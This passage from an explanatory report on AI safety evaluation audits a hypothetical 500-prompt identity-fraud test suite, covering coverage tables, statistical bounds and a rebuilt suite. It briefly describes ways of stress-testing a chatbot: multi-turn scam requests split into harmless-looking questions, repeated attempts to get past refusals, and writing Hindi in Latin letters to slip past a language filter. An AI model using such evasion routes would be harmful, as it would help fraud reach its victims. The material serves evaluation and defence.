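Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) argues that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic recommends new and varied test data, partly so that models can't pass by recognising old questions. It also recommends testing with conversations in which another model plays the user, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point. In one example, a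 user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, so a suite of single messages would miss the problem.

According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advises people who report test results to state the statistical uncertainty, document the test configuration and check automated graders against human experts. In its guide to wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic also recommends testing the product the claim is about. Tests run through the interface for software developers are therefore weak evidence about a consumer chatbot.

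None of these documents is binding. The Network, IMDA and Anthropic all recommend variety, but none sets a minimum number of structures to test. Their reporting advice only calls for disclosure, so an evaluator could follow it with a very narrow suite by describing the suite's limits honestly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. According to the Network, the code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real-world conditions) and reproducibility. A suite of short English questions could hardly show external validity for an assistant whose customers write in several languages. Developers choose whether to sign the code, although the AI Act behind it is law.

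European aviation guidance is more explicit about data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning treats completeness and representativeness as separate requirements. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in real inputs. These requirements correspond closely to coverage and representativeness as defined earlier. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies that follow it are expected to define the operating conditions first, which operators of general-purpose assistants seldom do.

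### The parts of a claim

A published claim can be a few sentences long if the details appear alongside it. A reader needs the following to check it.

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions, filters, tools, settings and test date |
| Class and membership test | The definition, decisions on boundary cases and the membership test's error rates |
| Features and cells | Every feature and value, and who chose them |
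| Source of inputs | Logs, experts, templates or another model, with dates and exclusions |
| Duplicate rule | What counts as a duplicate, and the number of prompts before and after removal |
| Target population | Whose requests, from what period, and whether each request or each customer counts once |
| Independent inputs | The number of separate requests, wordings of each and responses to each wording |
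| Results and bounds | Tests and failures in each cell, the grader's error rate, and the inputs each bound applies to |
| Untested cells | Empty cells, and any known features that the table leaves out |

The operator should decide most of this before seeing any results. A claim that isn't about a rate doesn't need a target population, but the operator should state that it isn't about a rate, because readers may otherwise assume that a 100% pass rate describes ordinary use.

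### Auditing the 500 prompts

The company's announcement that its assistant "never helps with identity fraud" includes none of these details, so an auditor has to reconstruct them from the suite.

Under the earlier definition, a prompt belongs to the class if a complete and accurate answer would make identity fraud easier. All 20 templates openly ask for such an answer, so they all belong to the class. But the suite has no boundary cases or harmless contrasts.

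The prompts fill 10 of the 3,600 cells in the operator's table. Coverage looks much better if the operator counts feature values instead, because the suite includes 14 of the 28 values across the five features.

| What the operator counts | Covered | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| Pairs of values | 46 | 299 | 15% |
| Triples of values | 64 | 1,532 | 4% |
| Complete cells | 10 | 3,600 | 0.3% |

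All four percentages are correct. An operator that announced "50% coverage" without saying what it had counted would mislead most readers.

One tester invented all the templates, so the prompts reflect that person's idea of a fraud request. The suite contains 20 separate requests, each worded 25 ways. The tester did not sample these requests from a larger population, so the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for customers' requests.

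The auditor should check how the company identified refusals. An automated grader may mark a response as safe because it contains a warning, even if the response goes on to give harmful details. Business Standard lists this fault among Anthropic's concerns. A person spending 30 seconds on each response could read all 500 in just over four hours, so the company has no reason to rely on the grader alone.

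**Adversaries.** Nobody replied to a refusal, changed the request or tried again.

If the 500 responses were generated independently, the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate for these prompts is 0.6%. The cautious bound for similar requests is 14%, but that calculation treats the 20 templates as a random sample, which they are not. The company could publish the 14% only if it also stated that assumption.

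If the auditor finds no hidden failures among the responses, the strongest claim the company can make is something like this:

> On 1 October, we tested version 4 of our assistant on 20 requests for help with identity fraud, each worded 25 ways, and it refused all 500 prompts. Every prompt was a single English message that stated its purpose openly. We are 95% confident that the assistant's average failure rate on these prompts is below 0.6%. We did not test other languages, other forms of request, longer conversations or attempts to get round a refusal.

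The company cannot shorten this to "refuses openly worded English requests for help with identity fraud", because it tested only 20 of the many such requests. Its only reason to think the assistant would refuse the rest is that they seem similar.

### The same budget, spent differently

Suppose the company keeps its budget of 500 tests and counts a whole conversation as one test. It could rebuild the suite as follows.

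| Part of the suite | Tests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real fraud requests | 300 | Estimate a failure rate |
| Prompts designed to cover every pair of feature values | 60 | Look for weaknesses in particular languages, forms and contexts |
| Prompts by a fraud investigator who has not seen the company's table | 40 | Find missing features and kinds of fraud |
| Attempts to get round refusals, ten by each of six testers | 60 | Imitate an adversary |
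| Harmless contrasts | 40 | Check that the assistant still answers ordinary questions |

The real requests don't have to be written, but finding them takes work. In an earlier example, one conversation in 1,000 contained a fraud request, and an automated membership test found 90% of those while wrongly admitting 1% of the rest. At those rates, the company would have to search about 333,000 conversations to find 300 fraud requests. The test would also admit about 3,300 harmless conversations. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 30 hours to read all the conversations it admitted.

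The program would also miss about 33 fraud requests. If the assistant helped with all of them, its overall failure rate on fraud requests could be almost 11%, even if it was below 1% on the ones the program found. Anyone making the claim should therefore state that the sample comes from requests the program detected. Random checks of the discarded conversations would not help much, because only about one in 10,000 would contain a fraud request.

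If the assistant gives no help with fraud and answers the harmless contrasts properly, the company could write:

> In November, we tested version 4 of our assistant with the instructions and filters that customers get. It refused all 300 identity fraud requests that we sampled at random from those our filter found in customers' conversations from January to March. We are 95% confident that it would help with fewer than 1% of the requests in that population. It also refused 60 prompts covering every pair of values in our published table of five features, and 40 prompts by an outside investigator. Six testers each tried ten times to get round its refusals, and none succeeded. We did not test images, voice messages or languages outside the table, and a more persistent attacker might succeed.

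This claim is much stronger than the first, though it still falls short of "never". The 1% bound applies to the first quarter's requests, and using it for next year's requires assuming that customers will ask for similar things in similar ways. The 60 designed prompts fill only 60 cells. They include 12 in each language and six for each kind of fraud, so even if they were random samples, the upper bounds would be about 22% for a language and 39% for a kind. They are meant to expose large weaknesses, not to rule out small ones. The six testers' 60 attempts count as only about six independent tests.

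If the company instead moved 240 tests from the random sample to the designed part, it could cover every triple of values, but the bound from the remaining 60 real requests would rise to about 5%. An operator more worried about determined criminals than about its average customer might accept the higher bound.

The rebuilt suite is also more likely to find failures. If the assistant helps with 20% of requests about pasted documents, the ten designed prompts in that form have an 89% chance of exposing the weakness, which the original 500 prompts could not have exposed. If the company finds three failures among the 300 real requests, it can describe them and report a failure rate of 1%, with an upper bound of about 2.6%. To claim an upper bound below that after fixing the failures, it needs a fresh sample.

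The company should keep the failing prompts, with variations, as regression tests. Similarly, when OpenAI's auditor agents expose a gap in its tests, OpenAI validates the finding and then builds a fixed evaluation around it. OpenAI also warns that evidence sufficient for one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next, so the company's coverage claim should lapse when the company changes the model.

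### Common faults

Many weak claims have faults that a reader can spot without access to the system.

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Templates inflate the count | The total is a neat product, such as 20 × 25, and many prompts share a sentence pattern | The number of separate requests, and bounds recalculated for similar requests |
| The builder's own taxonomy measures coverage | Coverage is near 100%, and the same list supplied both the prompts and the cells | Coverage measured against an outside list |
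| An average hides an empty cell | The report gives one overall rate and no counts for each cell | Tests and failures in every cell, including cells with no tests |
| The clean result comes from published prompts | The prompts were public before the model's training ended | Results on private or newly written prompts |
| A bound has no population | The report says "95% confident" but not how anyone chose the inputs | The sampling procedure |
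| The class changed after testing | The report includes fewer prompts than the test plan | The removed prompts, with reasons |
| The tested system is not the product | The instructions, filters or tools differ from what customers get | A test of the complete product |

Empty cells can make a reported failure rate much too low. Suppose a report gives a failure rate of 0.5% for a class with 60 equally common cells, but six of them contain no tests. If the assistant always fails in those six, its true failure rate is over 10%. The reported average is correct for the other 54 cells, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

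Published prompts are a problem because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). It began with models that handle images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, has also built a private test of 600 chemistry questions with NIST. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has a commercial interest in private tests, but the experiments on duplicates in training data also support the executive's claim.

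Keeping prompts private prevents contamination but makes the suite harder for outsiders to audit. If the fraud suite had been private, readers would have seen 500 refusals without learning that each template had 25 paraphrases. The company can keep most of its prompts private and still publish the list of cells, the number of separate requests in each, and a random sample of prompts that it then retires from the test. It can also let an independent reviewer read the whole suite, so that readers don't have to take its diversity on trust.

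### Whether diversity is affordable

Testing every structure would take more time than an operator has. At 20 minutes to write, check and judge each prompt, a single test in each of the 3,600 cells would take 1,200 hours. A 1% bound for every cell would require 299 clean tests per cell, or more than a million in total, and the table would still omit features that nobody had thought of. The guidance allows for limited budgets. The Network tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost and regards the use of cheaper versions of tests as an open question, while IMDA wants datasets small enough for people to review.

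The company can make its original claim accurate by narrowing it, without running another test. A limited budget is a good reason to run a small suite, but it doesn't justify describing the results as if the suite had been large. It is also a poor defence of this suite, because the rebuilt version uses the same number of tests. The rebuilt version may take more work, since film scripts and long conversations take longer to write than paraphrases, but 60 designed prompts at 20 minutes each take only 20 hours.

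A narrower claim can cost the company sales, though. Customers may prefer a competitor that says "never", and a business buyer may need assurance about the very cases the company left out. Narrowing the claim also doesn't make the assistant safer. If the assistant helps with fraud in Vietnamese, disclosing that nobody tested Vietnamese keeps readers from being misled but doesn't protect the victims of the fraud.

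The company can partly address this by narrowing the product along with the claim, much as an aircraft manufacturer limits the conditions in which a system may operate. If it cannot afford to test Hindi and Vietnamese, it can launch in the other three languages first, which reduces the table from 3,600 cells to 2,160. It then has to test the filter that blocks Hindi and Vietnamese, because users may try to get past it, for example by writing Hindi in Latin letters.
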